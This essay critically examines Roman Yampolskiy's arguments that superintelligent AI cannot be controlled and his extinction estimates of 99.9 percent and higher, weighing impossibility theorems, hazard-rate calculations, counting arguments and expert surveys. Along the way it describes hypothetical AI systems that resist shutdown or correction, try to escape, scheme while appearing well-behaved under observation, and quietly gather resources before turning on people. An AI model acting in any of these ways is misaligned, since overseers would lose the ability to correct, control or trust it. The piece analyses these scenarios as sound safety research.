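That collection covers 13 fields, from control theory to astronomy. Yampolskiy connects the results to his thesis with the rule that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving a subproblem known to be unsolvable. The rule is valid, but it is hard to show that control requires solving each subproblem in the perfect form that the theorem rules out.

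One of his own quotations suggests that it may not. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, pointed out that a regulator that responds to errors can never be perfect. A thermostat detects heat loss only when the temperature drops. If it kept the temperature exactly constant, it would never receive the information it needed to do so. A thermostat of this kind therefore cannot be perfect, but ordinary ones keep houses comfortable.

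Ashby's law of requisite variety is a more serious test, because it limits what any regulator can do. If a system faces 12 different disturbances and its regulator has three possible responses, at least one response must cover four or more disturbances. If different disturbances also have different results under any one response, at least four results remain possible. Yampolskiy applies the law to the superintelligence itself. To stay safe in a world of nearly endless possibilities, it would need a huge variety of responses, and he infers that nobody could limit what it came up with without taking away the variety it needed. But the law concerns how many different responses a regulator has, not which ones. A doctor who may not prescribe one dangerous drug can still treat almost every illness with others. Often one response also has the same result for many disturbances, as when a locked door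 keeps out everyone without a key, and this reduces the variety needed.

Yampolskiy also cites the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ashby. Under this theorem, the simplest optimal regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and he argues that people cannot model a superintelligence. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem concerns optimal control, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

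Other results in the collection have little to do with control. If two groups of borrowers repay their loans at different rates, no imperfect predictor can have the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate, and equally reliable positive predictions for both groups. This matters a great deal for fair lending, but a bank that has to give up one of the three still controls its software.

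Yampolskiy argues that imperfect solutions are not enough because a general AI can fail in infinitely many ways, and its defenders have to prevent them all, while an attacker needs to find only one. A single safeguard can prevent infinitely many failures, as a spending limit rules out infinitely many possible purchases, so the number of failures is not much of a problem in itself. The attacker is more of a problem, because an AI looking for a gap might find it within a day, even if that gap would cause an accident only once in a billion years by chance. It is therefore reasonable to demand near-perfect solutions for an AI that is trying to escape, but much less reasonable for one that is not.

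### How the survey grades the results

Brcic and Yampolskiy grade each result by whether it has a proof and how rigorous the proof is. These are their grades for the results that bear most on control:

| Result | Class | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Deduction | Proved |
| Löb's theorem | Deduction | Proved |
| Uncontainability | Deduction | Proved |
| Unverifiability | Deduction | Proved |
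| Uncontrollability of AI | Deduction | Not rigorous; degenerate conditions |
| Unexplainability | Deduction | Not proved |
| Incomprehensibility (Yampolskiy) | Deduction | Not proved |
| Incomprehensibility (Charlesworth) | Deduction | Proved, for a narrow definition |
| Impossibility of switching an AI off | Deduction | Not proved; depends on assumptions |
| Unpredictability of superhuman AI | Induction | Not rigorous; unclear definition |
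| Unfairness of explainability | Induction | Not rigorous; proof sketch |
| Unsolvability of reward corruption | Induction | Proved |
| Goodhart's law | Induction | Not proved |
| Impossibility of unambiguous communication | Induction | Proved under strict assumptions |
| Limits on inferring preferences | Indistinguishability | Proved |
| Good regulator theorem | Indistinguishability | Proved |
| Law of requisite variety | Indistinguishability | Proved, for perfect information and infinite speed |
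| Arrow's theorem | Trade-offs | Proved |
| Theorems in population ethics | Trade-offs | Proved |
| Fairness theorem | Trade-offs | Proved |

The survey rates the theorems about programs, axioms and votes as better established than Yampolskiy's own claims about AI. Of unexplainability, incomprehensibility, unpredictability, unverifiability and uncontrollability, it marks only unverifiability as proved without qualification. It also lists no general proof that people will be unable to switch off an advanced AI, which would be the most direct evidence that AI cannot be controlled. Researchers have found that an AI would resist being switched off under some assumptions but not under others.

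Yampolskiy writes that one argument would be enough, and that he offers many in case some are wrong. If five independent arguments each had a 50 percent chance of being right, there would be a 97 percent chance that at least one was. If the five were all right or all wrong together, that chance would be only 50 percent. The survey traces most of the deductive results to a single source, Lawvere's fixed-point theorem, which captures the kind of self-reference found in the liar paradox. This shared source does not make the theorems less certain, but it means one reply may answer several of them. If an engineer can get around Rice's theorem by accepting a checker that rejects some safe systems, the same checker gets around uncontainability and much of unverifiability.

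The limits could instead add up as a series of small risks. Suppose control depended on ten things going right, each with an independent 95 percent chance. All ten would go right only about 60 percent of the time, although none of them was impossible. This argument would be much harder to answer than Yampolskiy's, because it does not assume that control must be perfect. But it would need estimates of how likely each failure was and how often one safeguard could make up for another, which impossibility proofs do not provide.

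### From incomplete control to no control

Yampolskiy introduces his proofs by setting out to show that people cannot have both safety and control "with 100% certainty". By the end of the paper, he writes that no safe design for a superintelligence exists and that such a system is "uncontrollable to begin with". He has moved from a claim about complete control to one that denies people any control worth having, without proving anything in between that would justify it. A driver on an icy road does not have complete control of the car, but it would be odd to call the car uncontrollable.

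His description of complete control includes being able to set an AI's intelligence to a chosen range, such as an IQ of 70 to 80, to remove a single ability, such as remembering faces, and to give the AI any moral code. Nobody has that much control over a dog or an employee. He also says that control means having the final say over what the system does, which is closer to what most people would mean. People might have the final say over an AI without being able to change it in all these ways.

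Yampolskiy also argues that nobody can show a non-deterministic system to be 100 percent safe, and that deterministic systems cope too poorly with new situations to be superintelligent. Earlier in the paper, he calls the control of deterministic systems "theoretically solvable". But developers can make a neural network deterministic by fixing the random numbers it uses. It then gives the same output for the same input and is no less capable. Rice's theorem also applies to deterministic programs, so determinism does not separate the systems people can control from those they cannot.

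The number of AIs that people have to control also changes. Yampolskiy quotes Dustin Juliano's argument about the "global" control problem, which is to keep every advanced AI under control. Someone could take an AI that had been proved safe, strip out its safety features and spread copies that nobody could recall. This would be a serious problem for governments, but it does not show that the original AI was uncontrollable, which the uncontrollability thesis requires because it is supposed to hold for every design.

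He thinks malicious users are the hardest problem for his opponents. He argues that an AI either obeys malicious people, which makes it unsafe, or resists their control, in which case everyone else loses control of it too. But an AI could refuse some orders, or some people, without refusing everyone, just as a pharmacist can refuse a forged prescription and still fill genuine ones. The AI would make mistakes, and the people it refused would lose some control, but both problems are matters of degree.

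### Whether the less intelligent can control the more intelligent

Yampolskiy writes that "whoever is more intelligent will be in control." None of the theorems implies this claim, and it would still be a reason for worry if they all turned out to be irrelevant. He supports it partly by arguing that a mechanism that controls a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent as it, so people would first need another superintelligence that they already controlled, and so on.

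The regress assumes that a controller must be as intelligent as what it controls. But a locked cell can hold a prisoner who is cleverer than the guards, and clients instruct lawyers who know far more law than they do. These examples are only mildly reassuring, because differences in intelligence between people are small compared with the gap Yampolskiy has in mind. One of the writers he quotes points out that humans control tigers by being smarter, not stronger.

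Researchers disagree about what happens when an agent is smarter than the person it works for. The economist Robin Hanson argues that the losses from such arrangements tend to be bounded, according to Rohin Shah's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, a newsletter summarising four interviews. Shah, an AI safety researcher, finds this very hard to believe of perfectly rational agents, and says he and others looked for papers on the question but did not find many. Paul Christiano thinks people could probably breed animals slightly smarter than humans that were still friendly and docile (Bergal, 2019, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*).

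Shah expects that AIs ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use concepts that people understand, and that people could then have those AIs supervise stronger systems. Each system would have to control only one slightly more capable than itself. This plan would avoid the single enormous gap in capability that Yampolskiy's premise assumes, but an error at one step could carry over into all the later ones.

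The word "permanently" also makes the premise weaker than it sounds. The premise would hold even if people controlled superintelligence for 500 years before losing control, but Yampolskiy forecasts extinction within the next hundred years.

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers whom he quotes, accept much of the premise. They think controlling a far more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape. But they point out that people have a key advantage because, unlike a tiger's keeper, they design the system and choose its goals. Superior intelligence is not a threat in an AI whose only goal is to help.

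This is the best reply to the premise, but it depends on people being able to use the advantage. Developers choose what to train an AI to do, but they may be wrong about which goals it has learned. Even a loyal AI might leave its makers with little control. The physicist Anthony Aguirre asks readers to imagine being an AI that wants only to carry out the will of its creator, a potted fern. The fern has left some notes and can answer one question a week. The AI would have to make a great many decisions by itself, and Aguirre asks whether the fern is truly in control. The fern could hardly supervise those decisions, though it might be perfectly safe.

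Yampolskiy doubts that the people who build the first general AI will try to use the advantage. He writes that about 10,000 people attended a leading AI conference and perhaps 100 went to its safety workshop, so safety-minded researchers have about a 1 percent chance of building the first general AI. If they were ten times as productive as the others, their chance would rise to about 9 percent. That leaves a 91 percent chance of an AI he calls arbitrary, to which Rice's theorem would apply.

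The calculation treats the first general AI as the work of one randomly chosen conference attendee. In practice, large companies build the most capable models, and a few safety researchers can influence a system that hundreds of others work on. Yampolskiy also uses "arbitrary" in two senses, to mean any program at all and to mean one built without care. Rice's theorem is about all programs at once, whereas a carelessly built AI is still one particular program, though it would probably be harder to verify than a carefully designed one.

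### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy thinks the burden of proof lies with those who say AI can be controlled. He writes that the only way to disprove his findings definitively is to prove mathematically that AI safety is at least theoretically possible. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher's announcement of his 2024 book, adds that nobody should develop AI without such a proof. Other defenders of the thesis agree. In a forum discussion of *The control problem*, a critic suggested that an aligned AI could take care to make its first action extremely robust. A defender replied, "The burden of proof is on you," and said that insisting on this was like insisting that a number can be divided by zero.

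Requiring a proof that advanced AI can be controlled before anyone builds it has some appeal. A company that wants to sell a drug has to show that the drug is safe enough, and nobody else has to show that it is poisonous. But regulators ask the company for trials, not a mathematical proof. The lack of a proof also leaves open whether control is possible, so it cannot establish that control is impossible. And people sometimes work on a problem without a proof that it is solvable. No program can detect all malicious software without error, but companies have written useful antivirus programs.

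Yudkowsky objects that "impossible" has to cover every possible design, and he compares such claims to past claims that nobody could build a heavier-than-air flying machine. He notes that the possible minds include those of people, some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer. He says an impossibility proof would need to show that one of two things cannot be done with a low total chance of failure: keeping an AI's goals stable through many self-modifications, or tying its decisions to the outcomes its programmers intend. Yampolskiy quotes this passage, but the theorems he relies on rule out certainty of success, not a low chance of failure.

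The argument that early failures are weak evidence needs a correction. Yampolskiy quotes Christiano as giving a figure of ten years for clean algorithmic problems, but the quoted words come from Shah's summary of an interview. Bergal, who took part in the interview, gives the figure as 100 years. If the figure is 100 years, a few decades without a solution are even weaker evidence. Shah also doubts that the rule applies, because nobody has stated the problem formally without using vague ideas such as "trying to do something". He expects a messier problem that may take longer to solve. Early failure would then be weak evidence about whether a solution exists, but stronger evidence about whether people will find one in time.

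Much of the disagreement among people who work on AI safety is about that kind of difficulty. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses a scale by the researcher Chris Olah, on which making AI do what people intend might be as hard as building a steam engine, running the Apollo programme or settling whether P equals NP, a famous question in computer science. The post argues that nobody has much evidence against the Apollo level, and it expresses some doubt that the problem is as hard as P versus NP. The Apollo programme took hundreds of thousands of people years of work, and a company in a hurry might not attempt anything like it. People could therefore fail to control a superintelligence even if a safe design exists.

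## From no guarantee to near-certain extinction

If nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence, disaster is possible, but it could be likely or unlikely. Yampolskiy's p(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is at least 99.9 percent. To justify that number, he needs reasons to think that control will fail, not only that it could, and that the failure will kill everyone.

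### What the figures refer to

In March 2024 Yampolskiy posted on X that he was at 99.999999 percent. He linked to *List of p(doom) values*, a collection of such estimates kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. PauseAI defines p(doom) as the probability of very bad outcomes from AI, such as human extinction, but notes that people also use it for outcomes such as social collapse and often do not specify a period. In his post, Yampolskiy did not specify a period or say whether he was assuming that somebody builds a superintelligence. A few weeks later, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reported the figure as the odds of AI wiping out humanity.

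The figure of 99.9 percent comes from press coverage of Yampolskiy's June 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman introduced him as someone who put the probability at "99.99 and many more nines percent", then asked how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy all human civilisation in the next hundred years. Yampolskiy answered with an argument instead of a number. Altchek's *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance*, a Business Insider article, reported his view as a 99.9 percent chance of human extinction, though Fridman had asked about the end of civilisation, which some people might survive. Both figures are still in use. VladTV's *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy* had 99.9 percent in its headline in June 2026, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gave 99.99 percent that September.

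Yampolskiy explained the figure most fully in another interview, Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*. When the host asked whether he really put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 99.99 percent, he replied, "Keep adding nines." He based the figure on two premises, that companies will probably build a superintelligence soon and that nobody knows how to control one. He said he did not put it at 100 percent because his argument might contain a mistake or people might decide to build only narrow AI tools, though he thought the second very unlikely.

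So the figure he defended there already allows for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence. His remark to Fridman assumed that somebody does: "If we create general superintelligences, I don't see a good outcome". Someone who thought that a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, but that there was only an even chance of anyone building one this century, could answer either 100 percent or 50 percent, depending on whether the question assumed that one would be built.

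Without that assumption, the 99.9 percent figure is also a forecast of what companies and governments will do over a hundred years. If people would survive without a superintelligence, the chance that somebody builds one must be at least 99.9 percent for the figure to hold. Yampolskiy hopes the leaders of AI companies will stop out of self-interest, and he sees a small chance that they will coordinate. If that chance were 1 percent, the chance of extinction from superintelligence could be at most 99 percent. Malicious people might still use weaker AI to make a deadly virus, but he told Digital Disruption that this might not kill everyone.

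Raising the probability of extinction from 99.9 to 99.999999 percent cuts humanity's chance of surviving from one in 1,000 to one in 100 million. For comparison, PauseAI's list includes pulling the trigger ten times in Russian roulette. With a six-chambered revolver and a spin of the cylinder before each pull, the player has about an 84 percent chance of dying. It would take 38 pulls to reach 99.9 percent and 102 to reach 99.999999 percent.

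Yampolskiy says that he adds a nine to his probability of doom whenever he meets someone who expects doom for reasons independent of his own. Each added nine cuts the chance of survival to a tenth of what it was, so this is right only if each new danger would have a 90 percent chance of killing everyone by itself. The dangers must also be independent. Ten ways for a superintelligence to kill everyone are not independent, because they all require someone to build one.

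### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy told Fridman that controlling a superintelligence would be like building a "perpetual safety machine", which he said is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He said developers would have to create the most complex software ever on the first try, with "zero bugs", and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more while the system learned, modified itself and dealt with malicious people. He added that you get only one chance with an existential risk, unlike with a hacked account, where you can get a new password and a new credit card.

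The comparison with perpetual motion is weak. Physicists rule out perpetual motion because energy is conserved in every machine. Nobody has found a similar law under which every AI eventually becomes unsafe. The verification theorems show that no method can correctly sort all safe programs from unsafe ones, but they don't show how many programs are safe.

The impossibility of a "perpetual safety machine" also does not imply extinction within a century, as the forecast claims. If an AI stayed safe for 100 years and failed in the 101st, it would not be perpetually safe, but the forecast would still be wrong.

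A system can be safe even if nobody can prove that it is. For example, suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and harms people only if it finds one. Nobody could have proved this program harmless in 1980, but it was harmless because the theorem is true, and the proof mathematicians found in the 1990s did not make it any safer.

In simple mathematical models of harm, such as the toy program HaltHarm, a program that the axioms can prove neither safe nor unsafe must be safe. If it did harm, it would do so after some number of steps, and a list of those steps would prove it unsafe. This is little practical comfort, because people watching such a program could not tell it from a dangerous one that had not yet reached its harmful step. But it means that nobody can infer danger from the lack of a proof.

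Requiring a proof of safety may still be a good rule when a mistake would be fatal, but a system without one could have a 1 percent or a 99 percent chance of failing.

Yampolskiy has better evidence that advanced AI will fail in some way. He told Fridman that every large language model had done something its developers did not intend when someone tried to make it misbehave. It would be surprising if a far more complex system had no bugs. But most bugs do not make people lose control of a system, so his forecast depends on what a bug in a superintelligence would do.

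### How much damage a failure would do

Yampolskiy argues that the damage from an AI's failures is proportional to its capability, and he has collected past AI accidents to support this. A tic-tac-toe program fails by losing a game it should have drawn, and a spellchecker fails by misspelling a word. By this reasoning, the failure of a system able to affect all of humanity would do damage on that scale.

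A system's capability limits how much harm a failure can do, but most failures may do much less. A surgeon can kill the patient in almost any operation, yet most surgical slips are not fatal. Hellman's *Nuclear War* reported in the 1980s that the computers that warn the United States of nuclear attack produced 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980. A few came within minutes of starting a nuclear war, but none did.

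Yampolskiy would answer that nuclear weapons are tools that do nothing until a person decides to use them. An AI agent could act on its own mistake, and if the mistake was in its goals, it might try to stop people from correcting it. This is the best reason to expect its failures to be worse than those of earlier technology. It also suggests that "zero bugs" is the wrong standard, because a superintelligence could make many errors in arithmetic or grammar without endangering anyone. People need to avoid the errors that would turn it against them before they can correct it.

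A second chance depends on smaller failures coming first. Yampolskiy doubts that these would help, and compares them to vaccines. After an AI accident that killed 12 people, he says, the survivors would see that they were still alive, decide the danger was not so great and carry on. He also thinks a superintelligence might behave well for a decade while it collected resources and made backups. Both scenarios are plausible, but a 99.9 percent chance of extinction would require almost no chance that people notice a warning and act on it.

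Yudkowsky said, in a remark that Yampolskiy quotes in his 2020 paper, that he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of eventually solving the problem if it had 200 years and no penalty for failing. That view can justify great pessimism about a rushed first attempt, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that no design could ever work.

### Loss of control without extinction

Even a permanent loss of control might not kill everyone. Yampolskiy himself wrote in his 2020 paper that it "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk". One writer he quotes imagines human governments surviving as figureheads, as many monarchs did when their countries became democracies.

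Later in the same paper, he calls misaligned AI an "almost guaranteed event with potential to cause an existential catastrophe". He treats misalignment as nearly certain only "in the absence of an effective safety program", and catastrophe as a possible result. "Existential catastrophe" is also broader than extinction. Bostrom's definition, which the paper quotes, includes the permanent loss of part of what intelligent life could have achieved, which could happen with billions of people still alive.

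In the Fridman interview, Yampolskiy distinguished three kinds of risk: existential risks, in which everyone dies; suffering risks, in which everyone wishes they were dead; and ikigai risks, in which people survive but lose their sense of purpose because machines do everything better. Ikigai is a Japanese word for what gives a life purpose. Fridman suggested that most bad outcomes would be more like life in a zoo than mass death. Yampolskiy did not say how likely he thought each kind of risk was.

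If the probability of extinction is 99.9 percent, all other outcomes, good and bad, have a combined probability of 0.1 percent. Even a 1 percent chance that a superintelligence would keep people in something like a zoo for the rest of the century would limit the probability of extinction to 99 percent. Someone who counts all bad outcomes as doom could consistently give a higher number, but it would not be an estimate of extinction.

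There is a serious argument that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill people even if it had nothing against them. According to one definition of the control problem that Yampolskiy collected, an AI could achieve many tasks better by taking control of physical resources, which might leave people with almost none. The argument does not require anyone to foresee how the AI would kill people, just as a chess player can predict a loss without predicting the moves. Yampolskiy told Fridman that squirrels planning to kill humans would never think of the methods that humans could come up with.

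The argument is persuasive for an AI that gives no weight to human survival. An AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them if that meant giving up very little, as leaving them the Earth would if it had most of the solar system to use. Nobody knows how likely an uncontrolled AI is to care that much, but that chance would have to be extremely small for the probability of extinction to reach 99.9 percent.

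The forecast therefore requires four things to happen within the century: somebody builds a superintelligence, people fail to control it, the failure is catastrophic, and the catastrophe kills everyone. If each had a 95 percent chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, all four would happen about 81 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, that figure would be about 96 percent. For it to reach 99.9 percent, the four chances would have to average about 99.975 percent.

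### Adding up the risk over a century

Yampolskiy's demand for a hundred years without bugs suggests another way to reach a very high number. Even if a disaster is unlikely in any one year, it may become nearly certain over many years. The hazard rate is the chance of the catastrophe in a given year, if it has not happened before. If it has the same value h every year, the chance of a catastrophe within 100 years is

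1 − (1 − h)¹⁰⁰

The result depends heavily on whether the rate stays constant:

| Hazard rate | Chance of catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% |
| 4.5% every year | 99% |
| 6.7% every year | 99.9% |
| 16.8% every year | 99.999999% |
| 5% at first, falling by a tenth of its value each year | 40% |
| 0.1% at first, doubling every ten years | over 99.9999% |
| Even odds between 10% every year and 0.1% every year | 55% |

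A constant rate of 6.7 percent a year does not sound absurd for a technology that many experts consider dangerous, but it would have to apply from the first year. If nobody built a superintelligence for 40 years, and AI posed no extinction risk until then, the rate would have to be about 10.9 percent a year for the remaining 60 years.

People made the same kind of argument about nuclear war. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", according to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). Hellman compared nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette. A player who pulls the trigger of a 600-chambered revolver once a day has a 5 percent chance of dying in the first month, but would almost certainly be dead within ten years. He concluded that many small risks, added up over a century, make nuclear war "virtually inevitable".

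Snow's decade passed without a nuclear war. This does not refute Hellman, because his century has more than half its years left and the lack of war so far could be due to luck rather than safety. But his argument depends on the yearly risk not decreasing. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* points out that, in that case, even a very low yearly risk leads to near certainty over enough years.

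According to The Strategist, nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A frightening year can make people more careful, the opposite of the effect Yampolskiy describes in his vaccine comparison. Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, calculated the total risk of nuclear war if people keep reducing the yearly risk. If it is 1 percent this year and each year's risk is 80 percent of the previous year's, the yearly risks (1 percent, 0.8 percent, 0.64 percent and so on) add up to 5 percent, which is about the chance that a nuclear war ever happens.

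The hazard rate for AI could rise or fall. Yampolskiy expects it to rise. He told Fridman that defenders could keep up for a while, but the gap in intelligence would eventually become too large. More companies and countries might also learn to build such systems. If the rate kept rising, even a tiny initial risk could lead to near-certain catastrophe, as the table shows. The rate might instead fall if developers learned from earlier systems, or used a superintelligence that had turned out well to guard against others. Yampolskiy also suspects that the dangerous threshold would be crossed during a training run. If most of the danger lies in that one event, the years after it would add little risk, and compounding a yearly risk over a century would be the wrong calculation.

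Uncertainty about the annual rate also lowers the total probability of catastrophe. Suppose the rate is the same every year and is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent. Catastrophe within a century is almost certain at the higher rate and has a probability of about 10 percent at the lower one, so the overall probability is about 55 percent. Averaging the rates first would give about 5 percent a year, and wrongly put the probability of catastrophe at over 99 percent.

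That shortcut is wrong because each year of survival is evidence that the rate is low. After ten years without a catastrophe, the chance that the rate is 10 percent would fall from 50 percent to about 26 percent. Reaching 99.9 percent this way therefore requires ruling out a low rate almost completely, and none of the impossibility results gives a rate.

### Doubt about the argument itself

Yampolskiy accepts that he might have made a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how the possibility of a mistake should affect an extreme estimate, mainly for very low probabilities. Suppose a report calculates that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That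 is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument for the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues note that the effect is reversed for extremely high estimates, because doubt about the argument lowers them. Suppose extinction would be certain if Yampolskiy's argument were sound and would have a 20 percent chance if it were not. Someone 90 percent confident in the argument should put the chance of extinction at 92 percent. With 99 percent confidence, it would be 99.2 percent. To reach 99.9 percent, they would need to be 99.875 percent confident, which allows only one chance in 800 that the argument fails. To reach 99.999999 percent, they could allow only one chance in 80 million.

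People who were already very pessimistic would need less confidence in the argument. If extinction had a 90 percent chance even without the argument, 99 percent confidence in it would be enough for 99.9 percent. But they would need another good reason for the 90 percent.

Ord and colleagues also examined how often published arguments are wrong. They cite an estimate, from a statistical model of biomedical papers, that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 percent of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a minimum rate of serious errors, because many flawed papers never have to be retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. The Strategist's article contains a similar error. In it, a 1 percent chance of war every 40 years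 becomes a 99 percent chance after 8,000 years, but the chance over 200 such periods is only about 87 percent.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and the calculations. In Yampolskiy's argument, the theory includes theorems of Turing, Rice and Gödel, which are about as reliable as anything people know. The main worry is the model, which is the claim that controlling an AI requires what those theorems rule out. If that claim had a 90 percent chance of being right, the argument could be no more reliable than that, however certain the theorems were. In their survey, Yampolskiy and Brcic describe the proof of uncontrollability as not rigorous.

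Having many arguments does little to remove this doubt, because nearly all of Yampolskiy's share the assumption that control must be close to perfect.

Optimists who put the chance of extinction from AI at one in 10,000 need similar confidence in their reasoning. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told CNN that people who give such probabilities are making a wild guess. If he is right, nobody can justify choosing 95, 99.9 or 99.999999 percent over the other two.

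### Picking a mind at random

A different route to a number near 100 percent starts from all the AIs that anyone could possibly build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as a piece of software and argues that there are infinitely many. *Artificial Fun* (2016) adds that human minds are a tiny subset of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* describes how people get from such a picture to a forecast:

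1. A superintelligence will end up somewhere in a vast space of possible goals.
2. The goals compatible with human survival take up only a tiny corner of that space.
3. Unless there is a good reason to expect training to select safe goals, the AI will probably have one that is incompatible with human survival.

If one in 100 million possible designs were safe, and developers picked a design at random, the chance of picking an unsafe one would be 99.999999 percent.

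A "tiny corner" is hard to define exactly when there are infinitely many designs. If there is one safe program, there are infinitely many, because a programmer can keep adding lines that do nothing, and the same is true of unsafe programs. The share that is safe then depends on the order in which someone counts them. For example, half of the whole numbers are even when counted in the usual order, but only a third are even when someone lists two odd numbers for every even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), though this list also includes every number. A definite share requires a probability for each design, and those probabilities depend on how people build AI.

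The same counting argument would also imply that developers almost never write useful programs, though they do so every day. Useful programs are a tiny share of all possible programs, and typing characters at random would almost never produce a working chess program, let alone a superintelligence. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares such arguments to the creationist claim that evolution could not have found working proteins because they are only a minute fraction of possible proteins. Evolution does not have to find a protein in one random draw, because natural selection preserves small improvements.

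A lock with 20 dials of ten digits each has 10²⁰ combinations, so a thief who guessed at random would have almost no chance of opening it. But if each dial clicked at the right digit, the thief would need at most 200 tries, even though the number of wrong combinations would be the same. The chance of building a safe AI similarly depends on whether training gives developers some signal, like the click, when a system becomes safer.

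Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject a version of the counting argument that concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends to share people's aims while it plans to escape and gain power. That version relies on the claim that a schemer could have many different goals, whereas an AI that is not a schemer must have benign motives. "No evidence" may go too far, since the number of possibilities would matter to someone who knew nothing about how developers choose among them, but people do know something about that. If unsafe designs outnumbered safe ones by a million to one, but training was a million times as likely to produce any given safe design as any given unsafe one, a safe design and an unsafe one would be equally likely to result.

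Yampolskiy has answered the objection that developers do not draw at random. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he quotes Alexander Kruel's argument that each new generation of AI has to be better than other products at understanding and doing what people mean, or it will not survive research and the market. Yampolskiy replies that better does not mean perfect, or even great, and that almost all existing software is evidence of poor development. He is right about that, but even poor software usually does most of what its makers wanted, unlike a random string of characters. His reply also drops the assumption of a random draw and goes back to requiring perfection.

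Yampolskiy gave Fridman a stronger answer when responding to Yann LeCun, a well-known AI researcher who had argued that AI does not just happen to people, because they build it and decide what it becomes. Yampolskiy said this was true of older systems, whose rules programmers wrote by hand. Today, he said, developers provide data and computing power, and a model grows like an "alien plant" whose abilities they discover afterwards. Tests may show that the model is dangerous, but they cannot rule out that its behaviour will change later.

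Growing an AI is still different from picking one at random. Farmers bred edible crops from wild plants for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, by keeping the seeds of the plants they liked. This worked because people could usually tell that a plant was bitter or poisonous when they ate it. Market pressure and testing can similarly filter out an AI that misunderstands orders or insults its users. They work much less well on an AI that behaves well only while it is weak or being watched, because training that rewards good behaviour would reward that AI too. The design-space argument is strongest for such hidden goals, but finding out how often training produces them requires experiments rather than a count of possible minds.

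## How the estimate compares with others

Few people who estimate the risk from AI come near Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent. Other published figures range from less than 0.01 percent, which LeCun gave in 2024, to Yudkowsky's more than 95 percent. The figures are hard to compare because people often answer different questions and use different methods. Some answer by instinct, while others multiply probabilities or argue with rivals for months.

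### Surveys of AI researchers

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes the largest international survey of AI researchers so far. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded that existential risk was not the researchers' main concern. But the survey did not ask for a probability, and a researcher who put extinction at 5 percent could still name misinformation because it is already happening.

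A survey from late 2026 has a similar limitation. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the participating researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced kind. Someone could hold that view with a p(doom) of 2 percent or 90 percent.

The best-known probability comes from an older survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023 and about 2,800 researchers answered. According to its *FAQ*, the group asked about extinction or a similar outcome in four differently worded questions. The median answer was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other. For the question that set a limit of 100 years, the mean was 14.4 percent, because a minority gave much higher figures.

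The question with the higher median asked only about disasters that happen because people cannot control AI. The broader question included those disasters, so their probability cannot be higher than that of the broader category. Different researchers answered the two questions, so the difference doesn't show that any of them contradicted themselves. Still, it suggests that many answers were rough impressions, and that mentioning loss of control could raise them.

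Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes a related objection from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He was one of roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey, but he declined because he thought many questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and if others like him declined, the median may be too high.

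People who work on existential risk give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit on the subject gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. This is partly a selection effect, since people who think the danger is small seldom choose to work on it. Other experts may give lower figures because they know less about the subject. In one survey of AI experts, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas, though perhaps they had not read about them because they were not worried.

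### Experts against skilled forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people with different views. About half were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and the rest were experts on AI or other threats to humanity. The participants made their own forecasts, discussed them at length in teams and could then change them.

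The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the highest median of any group, 4.75 percent, came from people who study existential risk in general. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the superforecasters and the experts.

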